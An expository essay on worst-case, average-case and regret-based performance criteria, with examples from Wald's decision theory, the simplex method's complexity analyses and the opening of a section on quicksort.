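# Choosing performance criteria for learning agents: worst-case, average-case and priors over environments

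## Three ways to score a decision procedure

A performance criterion is a rule that produces a single ranking of procedures from their results on all possible inputs. Computer scientists use such criteria to compare algorithms, statisticians to compare estimators and tests, and machine learning researchers to compare agents that learn while they act. A worst-case criterion judges a procedure by its worst result on any input. An average-case criterion judges it by its expected result under a stated probability distribution over inputs. Regret-based criteria compare its result on each input with that of the best available alternative.

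The best procedure often depends on which criterion is used. The average-case criterion also needs a probability distribution, which a factory can estimate from years of inspection records. If an agent must learn in an environment for which no such records exist, its designer has to justify the distribution on other grounds or do without one.

### Inputs, environments and policies

An input is whatever a procedure has to work on, such as a list to sort or a sequence of symbols to predict. Some procedures, called agents, also influence what they observe next. Instead of an input, an agent has an environment, which receives its actions and returns observations and rewards, possibly at random. The agent follows a policy, a rule that maps everything seen so far to the next action. The designer chooses the policy in advance, but the actions still depend on what the agent observes.

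The general theory of such choices goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) describes a buyer who must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods after inspecting only some of the units, without knowing what proportion of the lot is defective. A policy specifies how many units to inspect, when to stop, and which decision to take after each possible result. Each policy has an expected loss for every possible proportion of defects. A lenient policy has a lower expected loss than a strict one if the lot is good and a higher one if it is poor, so neither policy is better at every proportion.

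If a policy does at least as well as a rival in every environment, and strictly better in at least one, it is uniformly better, and choosing it over the rival needs no further judgement. Wald calls a policy admissible when no other policy is uniformly better. Usually, many policies are admissible. In *Econometrics for Decision Making*, Manski (2019) quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". Ranking the admissible policies requires reducing each policy's list of results to one number, which means deciding how much each environment should count.

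The analyst can make the decision explicitly by choosing a prior, the probability distribution over inputs, sequences or environments assumed before any data arrive. Both the prior and its rivals require a list of possible environments. Wald treats every statistical problem as one in which the true distribution belongs to a given class. Today, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers is usually called realizability. If a prior gives the true environment probability zero, no amount of data will raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability.

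Worst-case reasoning depends on the list just as much. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, considers a robot that measures its distance from a wall by sonar. The sensor's specification suggests a bound on the error, but occasionally the sonar misses its echo and reports an infinite distance. If the engineer leaves such failures out, the performance guarantee can fail. If the engineer includes them, the worst case is always a useless sensor, so a worst-case rule ignores every reading. With a prior, the engineer could include the large errors and give them small probabilities. Similarly, Manski argues that a planner who uses a simplified model to choose a policy should still evaluate that policy across every state the planner thinks possible, including those outside the model.

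### One payoff table, three winners

Suppose an agent has three policies to choose from and might be in any of three environments. The entries are payoffs, so larger is better.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Lowest payoff | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.33 |

All three policies are admissible. Maximin, the worst-case criterion for payoffs, chooses the policy whose lowest payoff is highest, which is A. The rule comes from Wald, who worked with losses and so minimised the maximum loss. He thought it was, in general, a reasonable solution when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it.

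Laplace's rule treats the environments as equally probable and chooses the highest average, which is B's. Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, defines probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided the cases are "equally possible", meaning that we are equally undecided about them. The decision rule named after Laplace adds to this definition the instruction to maximise the average.

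The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a third rule in 1951, based on regret. A policy's regret is how much worse it did than the best member of a stated comparison class on the same input. Here the class is A, B and C, and the best payoffs in the three environments are 10, 4 and 5. A policy's regret in each environment is the best payoff there minus its own.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Largest regret |
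|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 6 |
| B | 10 − 10 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 |
| C | 10 − 7 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3 |

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. Neither of the other criteria ranks C first. C is not the best policy in any environment, but it is never more than 3 short of the best.

The average-case choice of B depends on the uniform prior. Under the prior (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which heavily favors environment 2, A still earns an average of 4, while B earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 and C earns 0.1 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.4. The average-case criterion now selects A, as maximin does.

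### Objections to the three rules

The standard criticism of maximin is that it depends only on the worst outcome. LaValle gives the example of a friend who offers either one euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros, with a small chance that the cheque will bounce. The worst result of taking the cheque is nothing, so maximin selects the euro, however rich and reliable the friend is. Minimax regret selects the cheque, because taking it risks a regret of 1 euro, while taking the cash risks a regret of 999.

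According to Manski, Savage's own objection was that maximin can make experiments pointless. For example, an established treatment might cure half of all patients, while a new one's cure rate could be anything from zero to one. Always using the established treatment guarantees a cure rate of one half. If the new treatment is worse, any policy that switches after good enough trial results still has a small probability of switching, so its expected cure rate is below one half. Maximin therefore requires keeping the established treatment even if every patient in the trial recovered on the new one. This is a much more serious problem for maximin than the cheque example, because the purpose of a trial is to learn from data.

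Minimax regret does use the data. With two treatments, the regret of a policy is the probability that it picks the inferior treatment multiplied by the difference in cure rates. Regret is small when the treatments are nearly equal, because a mistake lowers the cure rate only slightly, and when they are far apart, because mistakes are rare. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov computed the maximum regret for trials with 145 patients on each treatment. It was 0.01 for choosing the treatment with the better record and 0.05 for following a conventional significance test, which favours one treatment unless the evidence against it is strong.

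The result of Laplace's rule depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Suppose environment 2 has three variants with identical payoffs, and the analyst lists each separately, making five environments in total. B's uniform average drops from 5 to 3, C's drops to 3.8, and A's stays at 4, so A wins, even though only the list has changed and not the agent's situation. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem because repeating a column changes neither a minimum nor a maximum. A defender of Laplace's rule can answer that the three variants are not "equally possible" with the other two environments, but then the result depends on the analyst's judgement of what is equally possible.

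Regret has a different weakness because it depends on which alternatives are available. Suppose the table also included a policy D with payoffs of 0, 10 and 0. D would not be the best choice under any criterion above. But it raises the best payoff in environment 2 from 4 to 10, so A's largest regret stays at 6 while C's rises to 7, and the minimax-regret choice switches from C to A. Work such as Milnor (1951), *Games Against Nature*, had already begun comparing such criteria axiomatically when the statistician Herman Chernoff, in 1954, considered this kind of reversal a very serious defect. Manski points out that Chernoff gave no argument beyond the feeling that a reasonable criterion would not behave this way. Manski thinks the reversal should matter only if it makes the planner worse off, and a unique minimax-regret choice is always admissible. That seems right about welfare, but in practice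 whoever chooses the policies to compare can still influence the result.

Planners who can specify only part of a prior can use a hybrid criterion, which averages performance under each prior in a set and takes the worst average.

### Guessing one bit: the minimax theorem

The minimax theorem connects worst-case and average-case criteria, even though they look like opposites. A small game shows how. An environment holds one bit, and a policy guesses it, earning 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise.

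Always guessing 0 has a worst-case payoff of zero, and so does always guessing 1. Flipping a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of one half, because the coin matches the environment's bit with probability one half whichever bit it is.

If the bit has prior probability *p* of being 1, the best policy guesses the likelier value and earns the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* on average. This is at least one half, and it equals one half only under the uniform prior, where every guess is right half the time. The highest payoff that a policy can guarantee therefore equals the highest average payoff under the hardest prior.

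John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same holds for every two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For finitely many policies and environments the theorem reads:

*the maximum, over randomised policies, of the lowest expected payoff in any environment = the minimum, over priors, of the highest expected payoff that any policy achieves.*

A prior that attains the minimum on the right is called least favourable, because the best achievable average is no higher under it than under any other prior. A worst-case optimal policy is also average-case optimal under such a prior. The same equality is known as Yao's principle in the theory of randomised algorithms.

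The payoff table also has least favourable priors. Policy A has a payoff of 4 in every environment, so the best achievable average is at least 4 under any prior. Under (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) no policy averages more than 4, so that prior is least favourable, and so is the one that puts all its weight on environment 2. This is why the average-case criterion chose the same policy as maximin after the switch of priors.

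Minimax regret fits the same scheme. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) sets out the standard argument, which treats the environment as an opponent whose payoff is the policy's regret. Regret in a given environment is the best payoff available there minus the policy's payoff. The best available payoff does not depend on the policy, so for any fixed prior, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average payoff. In the table, playing B with probability one third and C with probability two thirds reduces the largest regret from C's 3 to 2. The corresponding least favourable prior gives environments 1 and 2 probability one half each. Under this prior, B and C both average 5 and A averages 4, so any mixture of B and C is optimal.

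The theorem's equality can fail if policies cannot randomise. In the bit game, the best guarantee is then zero, while the best average under the uniform prior is still one half. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) notes this requirement and adds that the equality can also fail with infinitely many states. For example, an environment might hold a positive whole number and require the policy to name one at least as large. For any random method of naming numbers, some targets are so large that it almost never reaches them, so no policy can guarantee a positive chance of success. But under any prior, a policy can name a number large enough to succeed with probability as close to 1 as one likes, so one side of the equation is 0 and the other is 1. Wald devoted a chapter to games with infinitely many strategies and the conditions under which the two sides are still equal.

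The theorem's least favourable prior is calculated from the payoffs, so the theorem is not evidence that the environment is hostile or that the prior describes anything real. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025), for example, applies minimax regret to trials comparing several treatments. For a trial with *J* treatments, the least favourable prior puts all its weight on exactly *J* points in the space of possible effects. That makes the optimal rule much easier to find, but hardly anyone running a trial would believe that only *J* combinations of effects were possible. LaValle makes this criticism of worst-case analysis in general. An average-case reasoner who put the probability of a bounced cheque at, say, 0.999999 would also take the euro, and one can ask for the basis of that number just as one can with any other prior.

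### The complete class theorem

Policies other than worst-case ones can also maximise expected payoff under some prior. Any policy that does so is called Bayesian. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under "some weak conditions", for every non-Bayesian policy there is a Bayesian one that does at least as well in every environment.

An example in Wald's book illustrates how the theorem narrows the choice of rules. A statistician must decide which of two known distributions produced a fixed number of observations. Of the countless possible rules, the Bayesian ones all divide the probability of the data under the second distribution by their probability under the first, and accept the second if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the prior probability of the first distribution divided by that of the second. These threshold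 rules form a complete class, which means that for every other rule, some threshold rule is uniformly better. A statistician who dislikes priors can still limit the search to threshold rules, but choosing a threshold amounts to choosing a ratio of prior probabilities.

The theorem eliminates none of the three policies in the payoff table, because each is best under some prior: B under the uniform prior, A under (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and C under (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), where the averages are 4 for A, 3.5 for B and 4.2 for C. It would eliminate a policy with payoffs of 6, 1 and 4. None of A, B and C is uniformly better than that policy, but an agent that tosses a coin between A and B expects 7, 2 and 4.5, which is more in every environment, so no prior could make the new policy best.

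The relation between admissible and Bayesian rules depends on how many environments there are. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2021) surveys the results. With finitely many environments, every admissible rule is Bayesian, and every rule that is Bayesian under a prior giving each environment positive probability is admissible. This correspondence can fail even when the unknown is a single real number. The usual estimate of the mean of a normal distribution is the sample average, which is admissible, but no ordinary prior yields it exactly. A Bayesian with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero pulls the estimate somewhat towards zero, and pulls it less as the prior grows wider. The sample average is the limit of these estimates.

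For infinite classes the theorem is weaker, saying only that under suitable regularity conditions, admissible rules are Bayesian or limits of Bayesian rules. The converse is false. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that the plain average is no longer admissible when the unknown mean has three or more components, even though it is still a limit of Bayesian rules. The regularity conditions also exclude many problems in which the unknown is a whole function or distribution. Duanmu and Roy remove these conditions by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. They show that a rule is Bayesian in this extended sense exactly when no other rule beats it by a fixed margin in every environment.

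These results show that a sensible policy has a prior, or nearly has one, but they don't help anyone choose it, because a great many policies with incompatible recommendations meet that condition. Bayesian statisticians have proposed default priors for people with no opinion of their own, but, as Manski observes, they have not agreed on one, and the choice affects the decision.

### Weighting strings by their shortest program

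One candidate for a default comes from the theory of computation and gives more weight to strings of symbols that a short program can produce. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) explain the construction in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K(x)*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then halts on a fixed universal machine, which is a computer able to run any program.

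A program that prints a million zeros needs only an instruction to print zeros and the number one million. Encoding the number takes about 29 bits, and the instruction adds a fixed amount that would be the same for a billion zeros. A record of a million fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so its shortest program has to contain the record itself and is about a million bits long. There are far fewer short programs than strings of this length, so at most about one in a million of these strings has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string.

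The universal distribution gives a string *x* the weight 2^(−*K(x)*). A string of a million zeros gets roughly 2^(−29), reduced by a constant factor for the print instruction, and a typical record of a million coin tosses gets roughly 2^(−1,000,000). A uniform prior over strings of a million bits would give both exactly 2^(−1,000,000). For the weights to have a finite total, no program the machine accepts can be the beginning of another. The total is then at most 1, so the weights are close enough to a probability distribution for most purposes.

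The word "universal" refers to dominance. One distribution dominates another if it never assigns less than a fixed positive fraction of the other's probability. The universal distribution dominates every lower semicomputable distribution, meaning one whose values a program can approximate from below, though with no way to tell how close the approximation is. Grünwald and Vitányi remark that this class includes every distribution with a name and computable parameters. The fraction is smaller for distributions that are harder to describe, halving with each extra bit in the distribution's shortest program.

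The drawback of this breadth is that nobody can evaluate the universal distribution exactly, because no program can compute *K(x)* for every string. The distribution is only lower semicomputable. It also depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes *K(x)* by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. A translator a few thousand bits long hardly matters for a string of a million coin tosses, but for a string of ten symbols it can affect *K(x)* more than the string itself does.

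## The simplex method: worst-case, average-case and smoothed analysis

The simplex method is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of choosing the best values for a set of variables under a list of limits. George Dantzig introduced it in 1947, and airlines, refineries and freight companies still rely on it for planning. It is nearly always fast in practice but extremely slow on some inputs, and since 1972 theorists have been looking for a performance criterion that accounts for both facts.

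### Moving from corner to corner

Suppose a workshop earns 3 on each table and 2 on each chair. It can finish at most four pieces a day, and at most three of them can be tables. If it makes *x* tables and *y* chairs a day, the linear program is to maximise 3*x* + 2*y* subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 4, *x* ≤ 3 and *x*, *y* ≥ 0.

The points that meet every constraint form a region with straight edges, here a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). With *d* variables, the region is a *d*-dimensional solid with flat sides, called a polytope. At least one corner always gives the highest profit, because profit changes at a constant rate along any straight line and so cannot peak in the middle of an edge.

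Checking every corner is impractical for large programs, since even a 50-dimensional cube has about 10^15 corners. The simplex method starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better value, and repeats this until no neighbour is better. In a linear program, such a corner is optimal. In the workshop example, the method can go from (0, 0) to (3, 0), where the profit is 9, and then to (3, 1), where it is 11. It stops there because moving to (0, 4) would reduce the profit to 8. Each move is called a pivot step, and theorists usually measure running time by the number of pivot steps.

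Often several edges lead to better corners, and a pivot rule determines which one to take. Dantzig's rule changes the variable that improves the objective most per unit. The largest-increase rule takes the step with the largest total gain. Bland's rule numbers the variables and takes the lowest-numbered one that gives any improvement. The simplex method is therefore a family of algorithms, and a result about one pivot rule need not hold for another.

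### Why theorists start with the worst case

Theorists usually apply the worst-case criterion separately to each input size. They call an algorithm polynomial if its largest number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and they roughly equate "polynomial" with "efficient". An exponential algorithm's worst case can double every time the input grows by one item.

The worst-case criterion needs no prior, which helps people who write solvers for linear programs, because they don't know what their customers will want to solve next year. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) mention users who fear that the simplex method will slow down when they apply it in a new field. A worst-case bound would still hold there, while an average over last year's programs might not.

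Worst-case guarantees also hold when programmers combine algorithms. Software for problems with whole-number variables may run the simplex method thousands of times, often on linear programs that earlier runs helped to create. If no run takes more than *T* steps, a thousand runs take at most 1,000*T*. An average-case theorem does not give this kind of bound, because the intermediate linear programs may not follow the distribution it assumes.

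Even if the distribution is right, combining algorithms can turn a polynomial average running time into an exponential one. Suppose an algorithm takes *n* steps on most inputs of size *n*, but 2^*n* steps on a fraction 2^(−*n*) of them. Its average is just under *n* + 1. Suppose a second algorithm then needs the square of the first one's number of steps. The rare inputs alone contribute 2^(−*n*) × 2^(2*n*) = 2^*n* to its average, so the combination takes exponential time on average.

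Worst-case bounds also cover inputs designed to cause trouble. A scheduling service that solves whatever linear programs its customers submit could stall on a single malicious one, even if it solves the others quickly.

### The Klee–Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published linear programs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. The feasible region is a distorted cube. A common textbook version in three dimensions is to maximise 100*x*₁ + 10*x*₂ + *x*₃ subject to

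- *x*₁ ≤ 1
- 20*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 100
- 200*x*₁ + 20*x*₂ + *x*₃ ≤ 10,000

with no variable negative. Dantzig's rule, starting with all variables at zero, goes through these corners:

| Step | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 80 | 0 | 900 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 8,200 | 9,100 |
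| 6 | 1 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At the start, *x*₁ improves the objective fastest, by 100 per unit, so the rule raises it to its limit of 1. It then raises *x*₂ to 80. Each unit taken off *x*₁ would now lose 100 directly but make room for 20 more units of *x*₂, which are worth 200. The net gain of 100 per unit is larger than the gain of 1 per unit from *x*₃, so the rule lowers *x*₁ back to 0 before it raises *x*₃.

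The path visits all eight corners, and the same happens in every dimension. The method first visits every corner of the lower-dimensional cube on which the last variable is zero. It then takes one step to the opposite side and visits the corresponding corners there in reverse order. If the smaller cube takes 2^(*d*−1) − 1 steps, the larger one takes twice that plus one, which is 2^*d* − 1. For *d* = 50 this is about 1.1 × 10^15 steps, which would take about 36 years at a million steps per second.

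Bach and colleagues cite reports from 1956 to 2023 that the number of steps on real programs grows only in proportion to the size of the program. At that rate, a program with 50 variables and 50 constraints should take at most a few hundred steps.

The long path is also avoidable, because the optimal corner is next to the starting corner and raising *x*₃ first reaches it in one step. The largest-increase rule would take this step, because it raises the objective by 10,000, compared with 1,000 for *x*₂ and 100 for *x*₁. So would Dantzig's rule if *x*₃ were measured in thousands, since its coefficient would then be 1,000 instead of 1. The example is therefore stronger evidence about Dantzig's rule than about linear programming, and for decades theorists could hope that some other rule would always finish in a polynomial number of steps.

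Researchers have found, for nearly all the well-known pivot rules, linear programs that take very many steps to solve. Disser, Loho and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds for Ranking-Based Pivot Rules*, prove that every rule in a whole class has programs on which the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. The class consists of all rules without randomness or memory that use only how the available moves rank by index, rate of improvement and total gain. It includes Bland's rule, Dantzig's rule, the largest-increase rule and any combination of them.

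### Borgwardt's random programs

If bad programs are rare, an average-case criterion should better describe the method's speed. Karl Heinz Borgwardt proved the first major result of this kind in work published between 1977 and 1987. He considered programs with *d* variables and *n* constraints, *a*₁·*x* ≤ 1, …, *aₙ*·*x* ≤ 1. Under his prior, the vectors *a*₁, …, *aₙ* and the objective are drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric under rotation, so every direction is equally likely.

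Borgwardt used the shadow vertex rule, which is easier to analyse than Dantzig's. It starts at a corner that is optimal for some other objective, gradually changes that objective into the real one, and moves to whichever corner is currently best. The two objectives span a plane, and the polytope's projection onto that plane is a polygon, called its shadow. The method follows the outline of this polygon, so it takes no more steps than the polygon has corners.

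The expected number of steps between the two optimal corners is at most a constant times *d*³*n*^(1/(*d*−1)). The factor *n*^(1/(*d*−1)) is close to 1 unless *d* is small. With *d* = 50 variables and *n* = 100 constraints, the bound is about 137,000 times the constant. Later work lowered the exponent of *d*.

The proof is sound, but the programs people solve in practice don't come from this distribution. Almost every coefficient in a Borgwardt program is non-zero, whereas Bach and colleagues report that in most real programs less than 0.1% of the coefficients are. In an airline's schedule, for example, a constraint on one aircraft doesn't involve most of the variables. Setting all variables to zero also strictly satisfies every constraint in Borgwardt's model, so the model leaves out the work of finding a first feasible corner.

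Ilan Adler, Nimrod Megiddo and others studied a different prior in the 1980s. They allowed any coefficients, including those of a real program, and tossed a coin to decide the direction of each inequality. The average number of steps then grows only quadratically with the smaller of the program's two dimensions (variables and constraints). But most programs produced this way have contradictory constraints. With two variables, the boundaries of 20 constraints are lines that divide the plane into at most 211 regions, while 20 coin tosses have 1,048,576 possible outcomes. At most about one program in 5,000 has a feasible region with any area, so the average mainly measures how quickly the algorithm detects that there is no solution.

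### Smoothed analysis: a bad program with random noise

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise in 2001. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the worst possible program, and nature then changes all its numbers slightly at random. The cost of an algorithm is

*the maximum, over programs, of the expected number of steps after random noise of size σ.*

Spielman and Teng (2008) explain in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* that the smoothed criterion lies between the worst-case and average-case criteria. With no noise it is the worst-case criterion, and with enough noise the adversary's choice hardly matters, leaving only the average over the noise. It is also an example of the hybrid criterion from the previous section, with a set of priors that contains one bell-shaped distribution of width σ around every possible linear program.

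In a short survey, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng compare smoothed analysis to blurring a graph of running time against input and reading off the highest remaining peak. A tall, narrow peak almost disappears, because nearly all the linear programs around it are easy, but a wide one remains.

Spielman and Teng proved that a simplex method using the shadow vertex rule has polynomial smoothed complexity. A polygonal shadow of limited size can have many corners only if it has many very short edges and nearly flat corners, and noise makes that unlikely. The size of the noise is meaningful only relative to the size of the program's numbers, so the theorem assumes that the adversary has scaled each constraint to a length of at most 1.

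Bach and Huiberts (2025) report in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the original bound was of order σ^(−30) *d*^55 *n*^86. For 50 variables, 100 constraints and noise of 0.01, this is about 10^325. A polytope of that size has at most about 10^29 corners, so the bound was too large to be useful there. The theorem was meant to show that a polynomial bound existed.

Later proofs lowered the bound considerably. Dadush and Huiberts (2017), in *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, credit Roman Vershynin with replacing the power of *n* with a power of log *n*. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, reduced the dependence on noise to σ^(−3/2). Bach and Huiberts reached σ^(−1/2)*d*^(11/4)(log *n*)^(7/4), about 7 million in the same example, ignoring constant factors. They also proved that no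 simplex method can have a better exponent for σ.

Bach and colleagues, who include Huiberts, nevertheless reject smoothed analysis as an explanation of the method's speed. One of their objections, which also ruled out Borgwardt's model, is that adding noise to every number turns all the zeros into non-zeros, so a smoothed program looks nothing like a real one. Spielman and Teng had suggested perturbing only the non-zero entries, but Bach and colleagues show that this doesn't help Bland's rule. In one version of the Klee–Minty cube, the rule takes an exponentially long path whenever certain coefficients lie between 0 and 1/2, even if they aren't equal. If the adversary sets them all to 1/4, small changes don't alter the path.

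The noise is also independent from one entry to the next, which can be unrealistic because entries in real data can be closely related. Bach and colleagues cite a standard test program called PILOT4, in which one constraint has coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819. If each of these changes independently by as little as 0.1%, the original solution misses the constraint by an average of 150% of the required value. The coefficients probably depend on each other in ways that independent noise destroys, even though they look arbitrary.

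Another of their objections seems weaker. They note that smoothed bounds improve as the noise grows, whereas the advice in solver manuals is to enter data as precisely as possible, because rounding makes solvers slower. But the bounds concern the hardest programs, and noise could shorten the longest paths on those while still slowing solvers on the ordinary programs that the manuals cover.

The size of σ is a problem whichever objection one accepts, because σ might represent measurement error, rounding inside the computer, or how isolated bad programs are. Each interpretation would require a different value and a different kind of noise, and the theorem holds even if none of them is correct.

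### By-the-book analysis: modelling the solver

Bach and colleagues presented their alternative, by-the-book analysis, at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The name refers to the textbooks on how to write a solver. The method's main rule is that the analyst first studies how real software and inputs behave, then turns these observations into assumptions, and only then looks for a proof. Analysts are usually tempted instead to prove a bound in terms of a convenient quantity and argue afterwards that it is small in practice.

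Researchers studying the simplex method read the source code of the solvers Glop and HiGHS, studied the manuals of the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. They found that these solvers differ from the textbook algorithm in ways that theorists had treated as incidental.

Solvers, for example, accept a solution that violates a constraint by up to a tolerance, typically one millionth, because a computer normally stores numbers to about 16 significant digits and solving the equations for one corner can lose ten of them. Since small violations are acceptable, solvers also loosen the constraints by tiny random amounts before starting, so the workshop's limit of 4 pieces might become 4.0000007. Developers had known for years that larger perturbations tend to work better, but had no theory to explain it.

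In the model, a solver perturbs the limits in this way and then applies the shadow vertex rule with a random starting objective. The expected number of steps is at most a constant times

*d* × √[ (*d* ln(*n*) *M* / η) × ln(*d N* ln(*n*) / (η ε)) ].

Here η is the size of the perturbation and *M* is the mean width of the feasible region, averaged over all directions. *N* and ε describe the scale of the objective and have little effect on the bound because they appear only inside a logarithm. The bound falls as η rises, which matches the developers' experience.

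The width *M* could in principle be enormous, so Bach and colleagues measured it. In most programs from MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark collection, it was smaller than for a unit cube. In the older NETLIB collection it was often larger, but seldom above a million. Manuals already advise users to choose units that keep the variables in a moderate range.

This is a worst-case guarantee on a restricted class of inputs. The only randomness is the solver's own, so the bound requires no prior over programs and holds for every program within the stated limits on width and scale. It covers programs with many zero coefficients, since the solver doesn't change the coefficients. The textbook Klee–Minty cube exceeds any reasonable limit, because in 50 dimensions its last variable can reach 10^98. The version on which Bland's rule takes exponentially many steps fits inside an ordinary cube, so the theorem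 applies to it, and the modelled solver needs only polynomially many steps.

The model still differs from real software. Bach and colleagues assumed exact arithmetic and used the shadow vertex rule to keep the mathematics manageable. Their bound is also far above the number of steps observed in practice. For 50 variables, 100 constraints, a tolerance of one millionth and a cube-shaped region, it is roughly 20 million steps, if *N*/ε is about a million and constant factors are ignored. The analysis gives a convincing reason why solvers avoid exponential paths, but it does not yet explain why they finish in hundreds or thousands of steps.

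### The results of 24 November 2026

The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. If a simplex method starts at one of these corners and the other is optimal, no pivot rule can take fewer steps than the diameter. Dantzig's rule is slow on the Klee–Minty cube because it takes a needlessly long route, not because the diameter is large. In 50 dimensions, any two of the cube's corners are at most 50 edges apart.

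In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that the diameter is never more than *n* − *d*, the number of sides minus the dimension. Francisco Santos disproved this in *A counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture* (2010). Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Santos's polytope has a diameter of 1.05(*n* − *d*), which is no obstacle to a fast simplex method. Researchers turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, under which some polynomial in *n* and *d* bounds the diameter of every polytope.

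That conjecture is false too. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI released an AI-driven disproof on 24 November 2026. The disproof constructs a family of polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial in the number of sides. Huiberts explains that this remains true even if a single step may cross a whole face, provided the dimension of the face grows more slowly than any power of *n*.

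The result rules out a polynomial simplex method that visits only exact corners of the original polytope. Disser and colleagues had recently described a lower bound for all pivot rules as "very much out of reach". The result does not rule out methods that change the polytope first. Real solvers do this whenever they perturb the constraints, and Disser and colleagues mention a theorem that every polyhedron has a similar one with a small diameter. Huiberts concludes that perturbation now provably speeds up the simplex method, since the perturbed version has a polynomial bound and the exact version cannot have one.

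Huiberts also doubts that the disproof matters much in practice. An AI system told her that the smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction has dimension 10^(10^19). Nobody could write down even one corner, because it would have that many coordinates and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Smaller examples may exist. Santos's first counterexample to the original conjecture had dimension 43, and Epoch AI's *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4* gives 19 as the smallest dimension now known. But unless someone finds a drastically smaller construction, no user will encounter such a linear program.

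A worst-case criterion that covers inputs of every size gives this polytope as much weight as the Klee–Minty cube, which fits on a page but would take a computer decades to solve. Both examples show that a procedure is not polynomial, but only the cube gives an engineer a reason to avoid one. Restricting the criterion to linear programs small enough to store would separate the two cases. The analyst would then have to decide which inputs are possible, as the engineer with the unreliable sonar did. Theorists would also have to choose a largest input size before classifying algorithms, which the usual definition doesn't require.

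OpenAI's other result that day was positive. It was a strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program, which means that the bound on its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. Linear programming has had polynomial algorithms since Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979, but their bounds also depended on *L*, the number of digits needed to write the program down. Adding digits to the coefficients could therefore increase the number of operations, as well as making each one slower. Stephen Smale included the search for a strongly polynomial algorithm in his list of problems for the twenty-first century. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs...*, had solved the special case in which each constraint involves at most two variables, or each variable appears in at most two constraints.

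The new algorithm has better worst-case growth than every simplex method that visits only exact corners, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should use it. The ellipsoid method has long had a better worst-case bound than the simplex method, yet Princeton's lecture slides *Linear Programming III* give that bound together with the advice "Do not implement". Interior-point methods, which cut through the middle of the polytope, also run in polynomial time, and commercial solvers offer them alongside the simplex method because they are fast on real programs. An engineer could not have chosen between the ellipsoid method and interior-point methods from a worst-case bound alone.

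## Quicksort: randomness, adversaries and inputs weighted by simplicity

Quicksort, which Tony Hoare published in 1961, is a method for sorting lists. Like the simplex method, it is usually fast but very slow on some inputs. These include some of the most common inputs, but adding a little randomness removes the problem. Quicksort is also simple enough that we can calculate its exact running time under several criteria.

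### Counting comparisons

The simplest version of quicksort takes the first element of the list as the pivot. It compares every other element with the pivot, puts smaller elements on the left and larger ones on the right, and then sorts each side in the same way. For the list 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7, the pivot is 4, and six comparisons produce 2, 1, 3 on the left and 6, 5, 7 on the right. The next pivots, 2 and 6, need two comparisons each, so sorting the whole list takes ten comparisons.

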